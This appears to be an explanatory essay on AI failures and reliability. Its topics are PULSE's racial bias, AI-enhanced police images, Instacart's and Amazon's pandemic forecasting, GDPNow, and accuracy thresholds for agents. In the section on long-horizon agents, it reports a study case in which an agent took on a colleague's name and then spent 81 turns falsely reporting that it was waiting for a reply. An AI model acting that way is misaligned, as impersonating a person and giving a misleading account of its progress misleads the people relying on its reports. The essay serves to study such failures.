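Face Depixelizer, an online tool by the programmer Denis Malimonov, was the easy-to-run version of PULSE. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 165* dates the failure to 20 June. After the picture of Obama as a white man appeared, Robert Osazuwa Ness, a machine learning researcher, ran the code on his own computer to check that the result was genuine. He got similar results for Obama, the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and himself. Sachit Menon told The Register (*Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases*, 2020) that PULSE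 sometimes worked on him but often turned him, an Indian man, white.

People using a public demonstration had found, in a weekend, a problem that the evaluation had missed. In a review of the affair, The Gradient concluded that researchers should publish interactive demonstrations as well as code, because demonstrations let outsiders find such problems.

Some of the early pictures may also have come from failed searches. Menon and colleagues later wrote that their first release didn't report "no image found" when the search ended without a match, so users could get a face that didn't fit the blurred picture. This matters because the matching error is the only warning PULSE can give. In *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* (2023), PULSE produced no output for 7,908 of 30,000 CelebA HQ pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, even with twice the usual number of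 search steps. The PULSE team had reported no failures in their original tests.

### Why the faces came out white

The PULSE team first suggested that StyleGAN had probably inherited the bias from its training photographs. Their revised paper cites an analysis by Salminen and colleagues, who classed 72.6% of the faces StyleGAN generated as white, 13.8% as Asian, 10.1% as Black and 3.4% as Indian. NVIDIA seems to have thought the photographs were varied enough. Its *StyleGAN2 pretrained models* page, which covers the successor model, gives the same 70,000 pictures "of different ages and races" as its measure against unwanted bias.

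These shares make white faces likely, but they don't fully explain the effect. A program that ignored the blurred picture and drew a StyleGAN face at random would return someone who isn't white more than a quarter of the time. PULSE had the pixels of a dark-skinned man to work from, which should have made that result more likely.

In Zentralwerkstatt's *There Is No (Real Life) Use Case for Face Super Resolution*, Fabian Offert noted that the training photographs were more diverse than PULSE's results, and passed on a suggestion by two other researchers that mode collapse was to blame. In the conference version of the PULSE paper, Menon and colleagues mention that a GAN need not cover its whole training data, but add that they saw no practical sign of this. In the revised version, they say that they may have missed it because of bias, and that mode collapse may have made the problem worse.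 Neither version compares StyleGAN's output with the make-up of its training photographs, which would settle the matter.

The revised paper reports three tests of whether the search caused the bias. Neither changing the radius of the sphere nor starting the search from many more random points had any apparent effect, though the paper gives no figures for either test. The third test measured how often PULSE found a match for each racial group in FairFace, a collection of photographs with a balanced mix of races. It found one for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and 87% to 90.2% of the other groups. White faces had the second-lowest rate, so differences in how often the search fails can't be the main cause of the bias. The test counted any match as a success, whatever race the resulting face appeared to be. Menon and colleagues concluded that the bias came from StyleGAN.

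Klingemann disagreed. He used the same StyleGAN with his own search, started it from different random points, and got more varied faces from the same picture of Obama, including more non-white ones. These are only a handful of images, and Offert called them marginally better, but they show that StyleGAN could generate other faces.

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) provide much better evidence in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*. They trained a newer version of StyleGAN on images of 80% dogs and 20% cats, so they knew exactly how skewed the data were. They then shrank 500 photographs of dogs and 125 of cats to 8 by 8 pixels and used the same generator to restore them with both PULSE and posterior sampling, which picks an image at random in proportion to how probable it is, given the blurred picture.

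| | PULSE | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Cats restored as dogs (of 125) | 101 | 70 |
| Dogs restored as cats (of 500) | 10 | 59 |
| Cats among all 625 results | 34 (5%) | 114 (18%) |
| All errors | 111 | 129 |

With posterior sampling, 18% of the generator's images were cats, so it could evidently produce them in about the right proportion, but with PULSE only 5% were. When the researchers reversed the mix to make dogs the minority, PULSE turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats.

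Jalal and colleagues explain this with Bayes' theorem. Suppose dogs are four times as common as cats, and a cat is twice as likely as a dog to produce a particular blurred picture. The picture still shows a dog with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or two thirds. A method that returns the most probable animal will always return a dog for this picture, and if no picture is more catlike, it will never return a cat. PULSE doesn't calculate these probabilities, but its errors follow much the same pattern, with a moderate imbalance in the data becoming an extreme one in the output.

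PULSE had higher overall accuracy than posterior sampling, 82% against 79%, so a developer who compared the two methods on that measure would have shipped PULSE, even though it gets four in five cats wrong. Posterior sampling only partly fixes this problem. It makes about as many errors on cats as on dogs, but because there are far fewer cats, it gets 56% of the cats wrong and 12% of the dogs.

Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) later ran a similar experiment with human faces in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*. They trained PULSE's generator once on a set of faces that was more than 80% white and once on the balanced FairFace set. They then averaged many faces, shrank the result to 4 by 4 pixels so that it carried no information about race, and gave PULSE the resulting pictures. An automatic classifier labelled about 97% of the output faces white when the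 generator had been trained on the mostly white set. When it had been trained on the balanced set, the classifier labelled none of them white and nearly all of them Southeast Asian or Latino. Balancing the training data changed which groups were most common in the output, but the output was still heavily skewed.

The Obama picture set off a dispute about the source of the bias. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that machine learning systems are biased when their data are biased, and maintained that the bias in this case clearly came from the data. Timnit Gebru, an expert on algorithmic bias, answered that biased datasets don't account for all the harms of machine learning. LeCun was right that the data determined the direction of the bias, but its size depended heavily on the method. A developer who had only collected more varied photographs would probably have reduced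 the bias less than they hoped.

The test pictures came from CelebA HQ, where nearly 90% of the people are white, so they had much the same skew as the generator. The team didn't notice that PULSE could change a person's race. Alex Damian, one of the developers, told The Register that they would have spotted the issue with a more varied set. He's probably right, but they would have had to see it in the pictures, because none of the paper's scores would have reflected it. Deborah Raji, who researches AI accountability, described the failure to test for this as astounding negligence.

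### Newer generators

Laszkiewicz and colleagues compared PULSE with four other methods, using 1,400 test faces in seven racial categories. They shrank each face to 16 by 16 pixels, enlarged it to 128 by 128, and had the classifier label the result. The table gives the share of faces whose label changed.

| Method | Trained mostly on white faces | Trained on balanced faces |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
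| Pixel2Style2Pixel | 56% | 37% |
| Pixel2Style2Pixel, fairness version | 46% | 30% |
| Posterior sampling | 33% | 31% |
| DDRM | 68% | 36% |

Pixel2Style2Pixel uses a trained network instead of a search to turn the blurred picture into a StyleGAN input. DDRM is a diffusion model, a type of generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Diffusion models largely replaced GANs for making images in the years after PULSE, so the last row is the most relevant to current software. DDRM did slightly worse than PULSE with skewed training data and far better with balanced data, but even with balanced data it changed the apparent race of more than a third of the people. Every method failed a statistical test for treating the groups equally, with either training set.

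The classifier is right only about 71% of the time on FairFace. The researchers allowed for this by testing only on faces it had labelled correctly, but it may still have mislabelled some of the outputs. The skewed training set was also smaller, with about 20,000 pictures against the balanced set's 87,000, so some of the improvement in the second column may come from having more data.

The benchmark predates the image generators of 2025 and 2026, which may well be less biased. They still have to guess the missing detail, because a 16-by-16 picture supplies only 768 numbers. A better generator makes better and more convincing guesses, but adding real information about the face would require more data, such as several frames of a video or other photographs of the same person.

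### Enhanced pictures as evidence of identity

The white man's face met the program's standard, but it was useless as a portrait of Obama. *Identity and Attribute Preserving Thumbnail Upscaling* (2021), which proposes a rival method, lists PULSE's failure to preserve identity as a separate drawback from its bias towards white faces. A version of PULSE that always got the race right could still produce a different Black man's face from Obama's photo.

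A witness who knew Obama would have identified him more easily from the blurred input than from the sharp output. Ness told VICE that Obama was clearly recognisable in the small picture, which is why the example spread. The output, a white man's face, still contains that information, since shrinking it gives something very close to the recognisable picture, but at full size the invented detail overwhelms it.

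Duke University's announcement of PULSE had said that the program couldn't identify people. After the controversy, the developers added a model card, a standard form that describes what a model is for and where it fails. It gives the intended use of the face version as "purely as an art project". The paper's introduction sounds more ambitious, listing medicine, satellite imagery and the diagnosis of disease as fields that need sharper pictures. In the card, the developers also claim that PULSE proves face recognition from blurry images to be impossible. That goes too far, given how many people recognised Obama. PULSE does show that a blurred picture can't single out one face among all possible faces. Such a picture can still help someone choose between a few known people, or rule some out.

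Offert predicted in 2020 that the police would end up using such software despite any disclaimers. In September 2026 a sheriff in North Carolina withdrew an AI-enhanced picture. Public Radio East's *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence to enhance* (2026) reported that investigators had used AI to clarify a blurry image of people they wanted to identify after a break-in at a speedway, and that the office had posted the result online. Sheriff Drew Robinson took responsibility, said that the software could create inaccurate representations of people, and limited the office to unaltered images from then on.

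In League City, Texas, police used a design program to sharpen a blurry booking photograph before releasing it, according to Police1's *Texas police review AI use after edited mugshot draws scrutiny*. They already had the woman in custody and didn't need the picture to find her, but the public still saw a face that software had partly redrawn. The department had no formal policy on AI. Neither report mentions anyone being wrongly identified. The risk of that is greater in the North Carolina case, where the picture was used to ask for names. If it had shown an invented face, people who happened to resemble that face would have been the most likely to be reported.

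Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* calls *State of Washington v. Puloka* the first major ruling on AI-enhanced video. Joshua Puloka was accused of shooting five people, three of whom died, outside a bar near Seattle. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on a phone, and the defence wanted to show the jury a version sharpened with a program called Topaz Video AI. A forensic video analyst testified for the prosecution that the new version had 16 times as many pixels as the original and contained information absent from the original files. The defence's expert, a filmmaker, admitted that he didn't know what videos the program's makers had trained it on.

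Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video on 29 March 2024, but the jury could still see the original. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, he found that forensic video analysts had not reviewed or accepted the method and could not reproduce its results. He also found that the video showed what an opaque model calculated should be there rather than what had happened. The ruling doesn't forbid all AI enhancement, and it doesn't bind other courts because it came from a trial court. A court might admit video enhanced by a program whose makers disclosed its training data and had forensic analysts test it.

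The rule also applies only to pictures that someone offers in court. Resch warns in *Digital Parallel Construction* that processing images earlier in the investigation may be more dangerous. If the police sharpen a face, get a name from it and then build their case on other evidence, the jury may never see the picture, and the defence may not know there is anything to challenge.

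## Case report: Instacart's forecasts of what is in stock

Instacart learns whether a forecast was right as soon as a shopper looks at the shelf, whereas PULSE's users had no way to check a stranger's face. When Instacart's forecasts went wrong in March 2020, its engineers had new data to fix them with, but they still had to decide how much of the older data to discard.

### From a probability to a product listing

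Customers order in Instacart's app, and a shopper collects the goods from an ordinary store. The store doesn't set the goods aside, so other customers can buy them first. Instacart counts the same product in two stores as two items, so it has hundreds of millions of items to forecast. Shoppers scan millions of items a day and mark others as not found, but the catalogue is hundreds of times larger than that, so most items have few or no reports.

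Instacart sets a threshold for the model's probability scores and hides items that score below it. The company describes the choice of threshold as a trade-off between selection (how many items customers see) and the found rate (how many of the ordered items shoppers find).

In a hypothetical store with 1,000 products, the model gives 700 of them a 95% chance of being on the shelf, 200 a 70% chance and 100 a 30% chance, and all these estimates are accurate. With a threshold of 90%, the app shows customers 700 products, and shoppers find 95% of what customers order if orders are spread evenly. But the app hides about 170 products that are on the shelf. With a threshold of 50%, the app shows 900 products and hides only about 30 that are on the shelf, but shoppers find 89% of what customers order.

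Suppose panic buying cuts the real chance that each of the 700 best-stocked products is in stock to 60%, while the model still predicts 95%. At the 90% threshold, the app still lists the same 700 products, but shoppers find only 60% of what customers order.

If the app lists a product that has run out, a shopper reports it missing. Shoppers don't report the opposite mistake, where the app hides a product that is on the shelf, because nobody can order that product.

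### What the fall from 93% to 61% measured

Sharath Rao, Instacart's machine learning director, called the events of March 2020 "a shock to the system". Customers stockpiled toilet paper, wipes, hand sanitizer, eggs and cheese. According to Instacart, the share of orders cancelled because items were out of stock rose sharply, and the company took on hundreds of thousands of new shoppers. Some of these new shoppers may have missed items that were on the shelf, which would have raised the cancellation figures and added false out-of-stock reports to the training data.

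By June 2020 the metric had risen from 61% back to about 85%. It isn't clear what these percentages measure. Vanian describes the metric as a way to evaluate how many items are found at a store, which suggests the share of items found, but he also writes that it was "correct" about 85% of the time, which suggests the share of predictions that came true. Neither his article nor Instacart's posts give a formula or the threshold behind the figures.

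The difference affects how much of the failure to attribute to the model. A found rate, like the parcel model's accuracy, can fall just because the mix of items changes. Suppose shoppers find 95% of ordinary goods and 30% of scarce ones. A found rate of 93% then means that about 3% of ordered items are scarce goods. Scarce goods would have to make up 52% of ordered items for a change in ordering habits alone to lower the rate to 61%. That seems too much even for March 2020, so ordinary goods had probably become harder to find as well.

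The recovery is just as hard to interpret. Raising the threshold can increase the found rate without improving the forecasts, because the app then lists only the items forecast as most likely to be in stock. Stores may also have restocked by June. The rise to 85% is therefore weak evidence that any particular fix worked, though it does show that three months of work and calmer shopping had not brought the metric back to its old level.

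### The first repairs and the choice of training window

Rao told Vanian that the engineers had made three changes. They trained the model on up to ten days of data instead of several weeks. They scored the items every hour instead of every three hours. They also retuned the model's hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust.

Training changes how the model turns evidence into a probability, while scoring runs the model on the latest evidence. If a store sells out of eggs just after a scoring run, a three-hour schedule can leave the eggs listed for three hours. Hourly scoring shortens that delay, but probably by less than it seems, because Instacart later wrote that shoppers' reports took several hours to reach the old system. In the same post, Instacart said that the old system ran scoring every two to four hours and that scoring the whole catalogue frequently was uneconomical,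 so the hourly schedule may have been temporary.

The shorter training window is the most instructive of the three changes, because it has a cost. Suppose that shoppers found a certain brand of eggs 95% of the time until five days ago and have found it 60% of the time since. An average over the last 28 days is

(23 × 95% + 5 × 60%) / 28 = 89%,

and an average over the last ten days is

(5 × 95% + 5 × 60%) / 10 = 78%.

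With a threshold of 80%, the app would still list the eggs if it used the 28-day average but would hide them if it used the 10-day average. Both averages are above the current availability of 60%. If availability stays there, the 10-day average will fall to 60% in five more days and the 28-day average in 23.

A shorter window contains fewer reports, so chance affects the result more. The table assumes four reports a day. The typical error is the root mean square error, which combines the lag with the effect of chance.

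| Window | Expected estimate five days after the drop | Typical error at that point | Typical error when availability is steady at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 89% | 29 points | 2 points |
| 10 days | 78% | 18 points | 3 points |
| 5 days | 60% | 11 points | 5 points |

The longest window works best when availability is stable, and the shortest of these works best after a sudden change. The 5-day window does so well here only because it happens to start on the day of the drop, which an engineer wouldn't know in advance. The choice is harder for rarely ordered goods. An item with one report every two days has only five reports in a 10-day window, so a single unlucky trip moves its average by 20 percentage points.

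Instacart's model was more complicated than an average, but the same tension applies. Rao described the decision as a trade-off between how much data to use and how recent it is. Ten days of data also include only one or two weekends, so they provide little evidence of how weekends differ from weekdays.

Other companies have the same difficulty over periods of years. *Beyond recency and magnitude* (2026) concerns safety stock, the extra inventory a company holds in case its forecasts are wrong. The company in the study used one year of past forecast errors, which was too little to estimate the rare large errors that matter most. Adding earlier years didn't straightforwardly help, since the errors in different years followed different distributions. The proposed method replaces the fixed window with a test of whether including each past error improves the estimate.

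### Instacart's later redesign

Instacart eventually stopped relying on a single window. The new model that Instacart describes has three parts, each with a different time span.

The general score estimates how often shoppers normally find an item, using between 7 and 180 days of data. The program starts with the most local and recent reports and widens the search until it has enough. One store's reports from the past week may be enough for organic bananas, while a product that people seldom buy may require 180 days of reports from the whole country. Widening the search reduces chance errors, but it should also make the general score for rare products slow to reflect a new shortage.

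The trending part adjusts the general score using data from the past 12 hours to 30 days. The real-time part uses an item's last known status and how long the store usually takes to restock it. It covers only items with a report in the past ten hours, about 1% of the catalogue. These items also get hourly trending scores, while the rest get daily ones. Instacart says this schedule cut computing costs by about 80%.

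The company also made its thresholds adjustable so that it could respond to changes before the model adapted. There were too many combinations of model and segment to set each threshold separately. In *Instacart's Item Availability Architecture*, Prescott gives an example with three models, three product categories, four retailers, two regions and eight groups of users, which would need 576 thresholds. His team instead set one base threshold per model and added or subtracted a fixed amount for each segment. During a shortage of baby formula, they changed only the amount for that category.

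A new threshold changes which errors customers see but does not improve the scores themselves. It helps only if items with higher scores are still more likely to be on the shelf. When a shortage hits one category, a separate threshold for that category is a sensible stopgap, because scores for other items may still be reliable.

Instacart also began to show customers some of the uncertainty by labelling products "low stock" or "many in stock", and it added a button for requesting an item that was running low. Instacart reports that afterwards fewer baskets contained items with low availability and orders rose.

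Prescott writes that the company brought order quality back to its level before COVID. He measures quality by the share of orders in which shoppers found everything, but his graph shows no real values, so readers can't compare it with the earlier 93%. The two measures can differ widely. If shoppers find each item 93% of the time, independently of the others, they find everything in 48% of ten-item orders. At 85%, they do so in only 20%. The grocery market had also become more stable by then, and the company doesn't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the new model.

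### Amazon's demand forecasts in the same months

Instacart needs to know what is on the shelf now, whereas Amazon has to forecast how much customers will buy, early enough to order the goods and move them to the right warehouses. In late February 2020, pandemic products filled the top ten Amazon searches in several countries in less than a week, according to the Benton Institute's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*. Gizmodo reports that in March Amazon ran short of bottled water and toilet paper, and that its one- and two-day deliveries fell several days behind.

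David Cox of IBM told Gizmodo that how often people eat out, for example, might predict where they buy groceries, but that this signal was no longer useful in the pandemic, when hardly anyone ate out.

Amazon was vulnerable because it had automated so much. From around 2014 it let algorithms do all the buying in some product categories, after trials in which staff had seldom overridden them. Salal Humair, a vice president, says in Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems* that a change of a few percentage points in the overall forecast amounts to several warehouses' worth of goods. Another vice president, Jeffrey Maurer, says that most of the systems treated demand for each product as independent, although customers switch to other products when one runs out. Panic buying must have made that assumption much less accurate. According to Fortune (2020),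 Amazon's skill at stocking only what customers needed became a weakness with toilet paper, because it left little to spare.

Amazon's account, written two years into the pandemic, is mostly about how it coped with a shortage of warehouse space. Before 2020, a tool for rationing that space ran for about eight weeks a year in perhaps two countries. During the pandemic it ran all year in perhaps a dozen. Staff also changed the inventory software to put urgent goods such as baby food ahead of things like camera lenses. One manager called the pandemic "a peak that lasted two years" and credited the methods Amazon had developed for planned sales. The comparison is limited because Amazon chooses the dates, products and discounts for its planned sales.

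According to the account, forecasts became substantially more accurate with a new kind of neural network, but it gives no figures for March 2020 or any other month that could be compared with Instacart's 61%. Northwestern Engineering's *How Amazon Moved Faster Than Ever During the Pandemic* (2021) reported that an Amazon vice president, speaking at a university event, named machine learning, AI and "even improvisation" as critical to the company's response. The mention of improvisation suggests that people did a fair amount of the adjusting.

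The new network was built to use its own past errors, which the previous one had few ways to do, according to Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon’s forecasting algorithm*. The idea has some experimental support. *TEFL* (2026) added artificial shocks to standard datasets and gave forecasting networks their own recent errors as an extra input. For three of the networks, the average error fell by roughly 5% to 10%. That gain is modest, and it comes only after the first bad forecasts. Amazon Science calls the pandemic's effect on demand for stay-at-home clothing "nearly impossible to foresee".

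### Google Flu Trends and signals that a company changes itself

Google Flu Trends, a model that estimated flu levels from searches, failed without an outside shock like a lockdown. CSET traces its overprediction partly to Google's changes to its product, which altered how people searched; news coverage also altered their searches. Google tried several times to fix the model before abandoning it, and released so little detail that the exact causes remain unknown.

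A product change could cause this. If a search engine starts suggesting flu-related searches to people who type "cough", more people will make those searches even though no more people are ill. A model trained on the earlier relationship between searches and illness would then overestimate the number of flu cases. The engineers who improve the search box may not even know that another team's forecast depends on it.

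Instacart's data have a similar weakness. The app's listings affect what customers order, and orders determine which shelves shoppers check. Once the app hides an item, reports about it from that store stop, so its score can stay low after the shortage ends. Prescott's team refreshed all scores several times a day, partly to give hidden items a chance to reappear. A refresh helps only if there is new evidence, such as a retailer's stock records or the usual restocking time.

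CSET considers machine learning safest where new data arrive continuously and no single decision carries high stakes. Instacart meets both conditions fairly well. A mistake might leave a customer without a carton of eggs, and each mistake on a listed item produces a correction.

### Forecasting models trained in advance on many series

Since 2020, developers have built large forecasting models that need no training on a company's own records. The review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes how developers train a model on many different time series, after which a user can give it the recent history of a new series and get a forecast without further training. Amazon's *Chronos-2* (2026) and Google's TimesFM work this way. Such models have no company-specific training window that can become outdated, but the user still has to decide how much history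 to supply.

The evidence on sudden breaks is mixed. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, 2025) tested three of these models on economic data. They lost accuracy during rapid shocks but regained it faster than classical models did. *Towards Reliable Zero-Shot Crowd Forecasting* (2026) describes a pedestrian sensor whose daily peak was about 40 for three days and 148 on the fourth. TimesFM did comparatively badly on the spike, possibly because it processes history in short patches and matches their local shapes.

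*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) is a larger test, using financial data. It compared nine pretrained models with eight standard econometric ones at forecasting how much the prices of 50 assets fluctuate. Only the smallest pretrained model beat the best-known benchmark at every horizon, and only narrowly. For forecasts one day ahead, its loss was 1.6% lower than the benchmark's, while the worst pretrained model's was 54% higher. The stock data run to January 2026 and so cover the tariff announcements of 2025, but the results are averages over long periods and don't show how the models performed during any one shock.

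In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM on road traffic under nine changes of conditions, such as weekday to weekend or peak to off-peak. In seven of the nine, the models did as well as before or better. On San Diego weekends, however, Chronos-2's error was 29% higher than on weekdays and TimesFM's was 8% higher, though the increase for TimesFM could be due to chance. A plain historical average was more accurate than both models.

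Standard measures of how far the data had shifted gave no warning, rating the weekend as the mildest of the three San Diego changes. Bishi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the way both models rescale the history by its own average and spread before forecasting. If traffic halves but keeps the same daily pattern, the rescaled history is identical and the forecast halves too, while a measure that compares raw traffic counts registers a large shift. An operator who ranked changes by these measures would have investigated the harmless ones first.

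Nearly all the added error came on Saturdays, when Chronos-2's error was 67% above its weekday level, compared with 2% on Sundays. The short history probably explains much of this. The models received 128 hours of data, a little over five days, so a forecast made at noon on Saturday used data going back only to early Monday, which included no weekend days. By Sunday, the history included Saturday.

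Instacart moved to a shorter history for its training data, but a shorter history did not help these traffic models. Cutting it to 48 hours made little difference, and cutting it to 24 hours made both models much worse. Recent data are a good guide when conditions have changed permanently, but when conditions alternate, the most useful data may be from the last time they were similar. A network trained on traffic that included weekends had an average error of about 15 vehicles per quarter-hour on weekends, while the same network trained on an equal amount of weekday data had an error of 29.

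The remedy that worked without training a network was to switch models by the calendar. Bishi and colleagues used Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average on weekends, and the combination beat either pretrained model alone. But pandemics don't follow the calendar, and choosing a model for each condition requires past data from that condition.

### Gold, tariffs and a growth forecast

GDPNow, an older, statistical model, produced the best-documented forecasting failure of the 2025 tariff changes. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta uses it to estimate the current quarter's US economic growth as data come out. On 28 February 2025, its estimate for the first quarter dropped from growth of 2.3% to a contraction of 1.5% (Pendered, 2025, *GDPNow*).

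Much of the drop came from gold bars, which owners were moving into the United States before tariffs could apply to them. Gold imports rose from $13.2 billion in December to $32.6 billion in January, which accounted for 60% of the increase in the goods trade deficit. GDPNow subtracted the bars from growth as if they were imported goods that people would consume, although they were only moving from foreign vaults to American ones.

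The surge was hard to spot even for Pat Higgins, the economist who built the model. The Atlanta Fed (2025) explains that the main monthly trade report put most of the bars under "finished metal shapes", while its line for gold stayed below $9 billion. The early report that GDPNow used in February did not separate metal shapes from other industrial supplies, so retraining could not have enabled the model to detect the gold from that report. Swiss export figures showed the gold and came out earlier, but the model didn't use them.

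Higgins removed gold from the trade calculation, and from 6 March the bank published both versions. Its economists later ran the corrected version on the data available on 26 February, just before the surge appeared, and the two forecasts were nearly identical (Atlanta Fed, 2025). A test at that point would not have exposed the flaw, because gold imports had been too small to affect the forecast much.

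In late April, the adjusted GDPNow forecast still showed a slight contraction, while the consensus of professional forecasters was for slight growth. The first official estimate was a slight contraction. Anyone who had dismissed GDPNow altogether because of the gold error would have missed a useful warning.

*postshock* (2026) presents software that adjusts a forecast after a known shock, based on how other series responded to comparable earlier shocks. Someone must first recognise the shock and find suitable precedents. In the gold case, Higgins had suspected the cause from anecdotes and foreign data but could not confirm it from US government figures until the full trade report came out on 6 March.

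## How much accuracy a task requires

The accuracy a system needs depends on how useful its right answers are, how much harm its wrong answers do, and whether anyone can catch the wrong ones in time. Instacart kept selling groceries while its accuracy metric stood at 61%, partly because a wrong forecast usually meant only that a customer went without an item such as a carton of eggs. Nobody would accept a similar record from a program that sets drug doses.

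### The break-even rule

Suppose someone gets an answer from an AI system and has no way to check it. Acting on a right answer gains b, acting on a wrong one costs c, and ignoring the answer changes nothing. If the answer has a probability p of being right, acting on it gains on average

p × b − (1 − p) × c,

which is above zero only when

p > c / (b + c).

| Cost of a wrong answer | Required chance of being right |
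|---|---|
| c = b | 50% |
| c = 99b | 99% |
| c = 9,999b | 99.99% |

**Drafting fiction.** A novelist can delete a bad paragraph in seconds, while a good one might save half an hour. If the time lost to a bad paragraph (c) is a ninth of the time saved by a good one (b), the novelist breaks even when one paragraph in ten is usable.

**Stocking a shelf.** If listing a missing product costs a shop as much as a sale earns, the shop should list any product that is more likely than not to be in stock. If disappointed customers tend to leave for a rival, the cost might be nine times what a sale earns, and the shop should list only products with more than a 90% chance of being in stock. Instacart's threshold is in effect a guess at this ratio.

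**Advising a patient.** The ratio of c, the harm done by wrong advice, to b, the benefit of right advice, depends on the question. Telling someone with chest pain to stay at home saves them a trip to hospital if the advice is right and may kill them if it is wrong. If c were 99b, the advice would have to be right 99% of the time. But most people would think a death far worse than 99 wasted trips, and if c were 9,999b, the advice would have to be right 99.99% of the time.

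**Identifying a suspect.** Arresting someone because a system gave the wrong name can jail an innocent person and leave the offender free, so c may again be thousands of times b. A detective who treats the same name as a lead to check risks much less. The accuracy required therefore depends on how the name is used, and a system that is accurate enough to suggest leads can be far too inaccurate to justify an arrest.

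In the rule, p is the chance that this particular answer is right, which can differ from the model's average accuracy. The parcel model meets a 90% requirement on average but falls far short of it on handwritten labels. The loss from an error, c, is an average, and rare disasters can account for most of it. If 99 errors in 100 each lose b and the other loses 10,000b, the average loss is about 101b and the required accuracy is 99%, although nearly every error is trivial. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for much the same reason, since averaging would hide the rare severe failures.

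Ignoring the answer can also do harm. If doing nothing causes harm n, the required accuracy becomes (c − n) / (b + c). For a patient far from any doctor, with c = 99b and n = 49b, it drops from 99% to 50%. Sometimes doing nothing isn't possible. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) gives the example of a car without a steering wheel, which cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger and must either swerve or stay on course.

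### Volume, chains and clusters

A system that handles a million cases a day with 99.9% accuracy makes 1,000 errors a day. Volume doesn't change the break-even rule as long as total harm grows in proportion to the number of errors, because if one answer is worth acting on, so are a million like it. But harm often doesn't grow in proportion. A company can phone ten unhappy customers a day, for example, but probably not 1,000. A failure that happens once in a million cases will almost certainly not appear in a pilot with a few thousand, but will happen about once a day after launch. If that failure kills someone, the company may have to withdraw the system after one day.

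The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps in a task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without an error in about 37% of its attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete 90% of such tasks, it would need about 99.9% accuracy per step.

In real tasks, steps aren't independent. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced where the error entered in 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. The median error came 18% of the way through the run, and later steps built on it. They illustrate this with an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Carrying out those turns without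 further error would not have completed the task.

Dependence can also help, because a later step may expose an earlier error. In 72% of the failed runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. These figures cover only failed runs, so they don't measure how often an agent notices an error and recovers. A language model annotated the runs, so some errors may have entered at a different step from the one recorded.

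How errors cluster can matter as much as how many there are. If the 1% of bad steps all fell within 1% of the runs, 99% of the 100-step tasks would succeed, instead of the 37% that succeed when errors are independent. Clustering does harm when one component is meant to back up another. Two sensors that each fail one time in 100 will fail together one time in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but one time in 100 if the same fog blinds both. Two copies of the same model are closer to the sensors blinded by the same fog. Lohn notes that differences among the human operators of a fleet give some protection against all of them failing in the same way, while identical software gives none.

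An error does less harm if someone notices it and can undo it, but an agent's errors can be hard to undo. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring the agent also doesn't recall a message or reverse a payment, and the restored agent may send the payment again.

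### When a person checks the answers

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish agents that assist a person from agents that act alone. A programmer can reject a coding assistant's suggestion before it takes effect, but an unattended customer-service agent pays out a refund without anyone checking it first. They argue that this chance to review suggestions is why coding assistants could spread so widely while still unreliable. They also argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

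The break-even rule can show how much a checker helps. Suppose a person spends k checking each answer, catches a share d of the wrong ones, and never throws out a right one. Using the system then pays when

p > (k + (1 − d) × c) / (b + (1 − d) × c).

With c = 99b and k a tenth of b, a checker who catches 90% of errors lowers the required accuracy from 99% to about 92%, while one who catches 40% lowers it only to 98.5%.

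Checking saves (1 − p) × d × c per answer. With the better checker and a system that is right 95% of the time, it saves about 4.5b and costs 0.1b. At 99.9% accuracy it saves about 0.09b, slightly less than it costs, so someone who stops checking a very accurate system may be making a sensible decision. If checking an answer costs more than a right answer is worth, the system is useless at any accuracy.

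Recent experiments suggest that many people are closer to the 40% checker. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned that those checks covered only basic functionality. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

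In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers did more checking than was required, so laziness doesn't explain most of the misses. But often they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds, which a test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed. Only 35 cases included a test that could reveal the defect, and in five of those the programmer saw the test result that revealed it but didn't recognise the problem. Good checking also took longer. Tasks in which programmers recognised the defect averaged 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 minutes for the others.

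A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task where the agent had obviously failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. The overall catch rate is also specific to these defects, since rates for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. One participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort.

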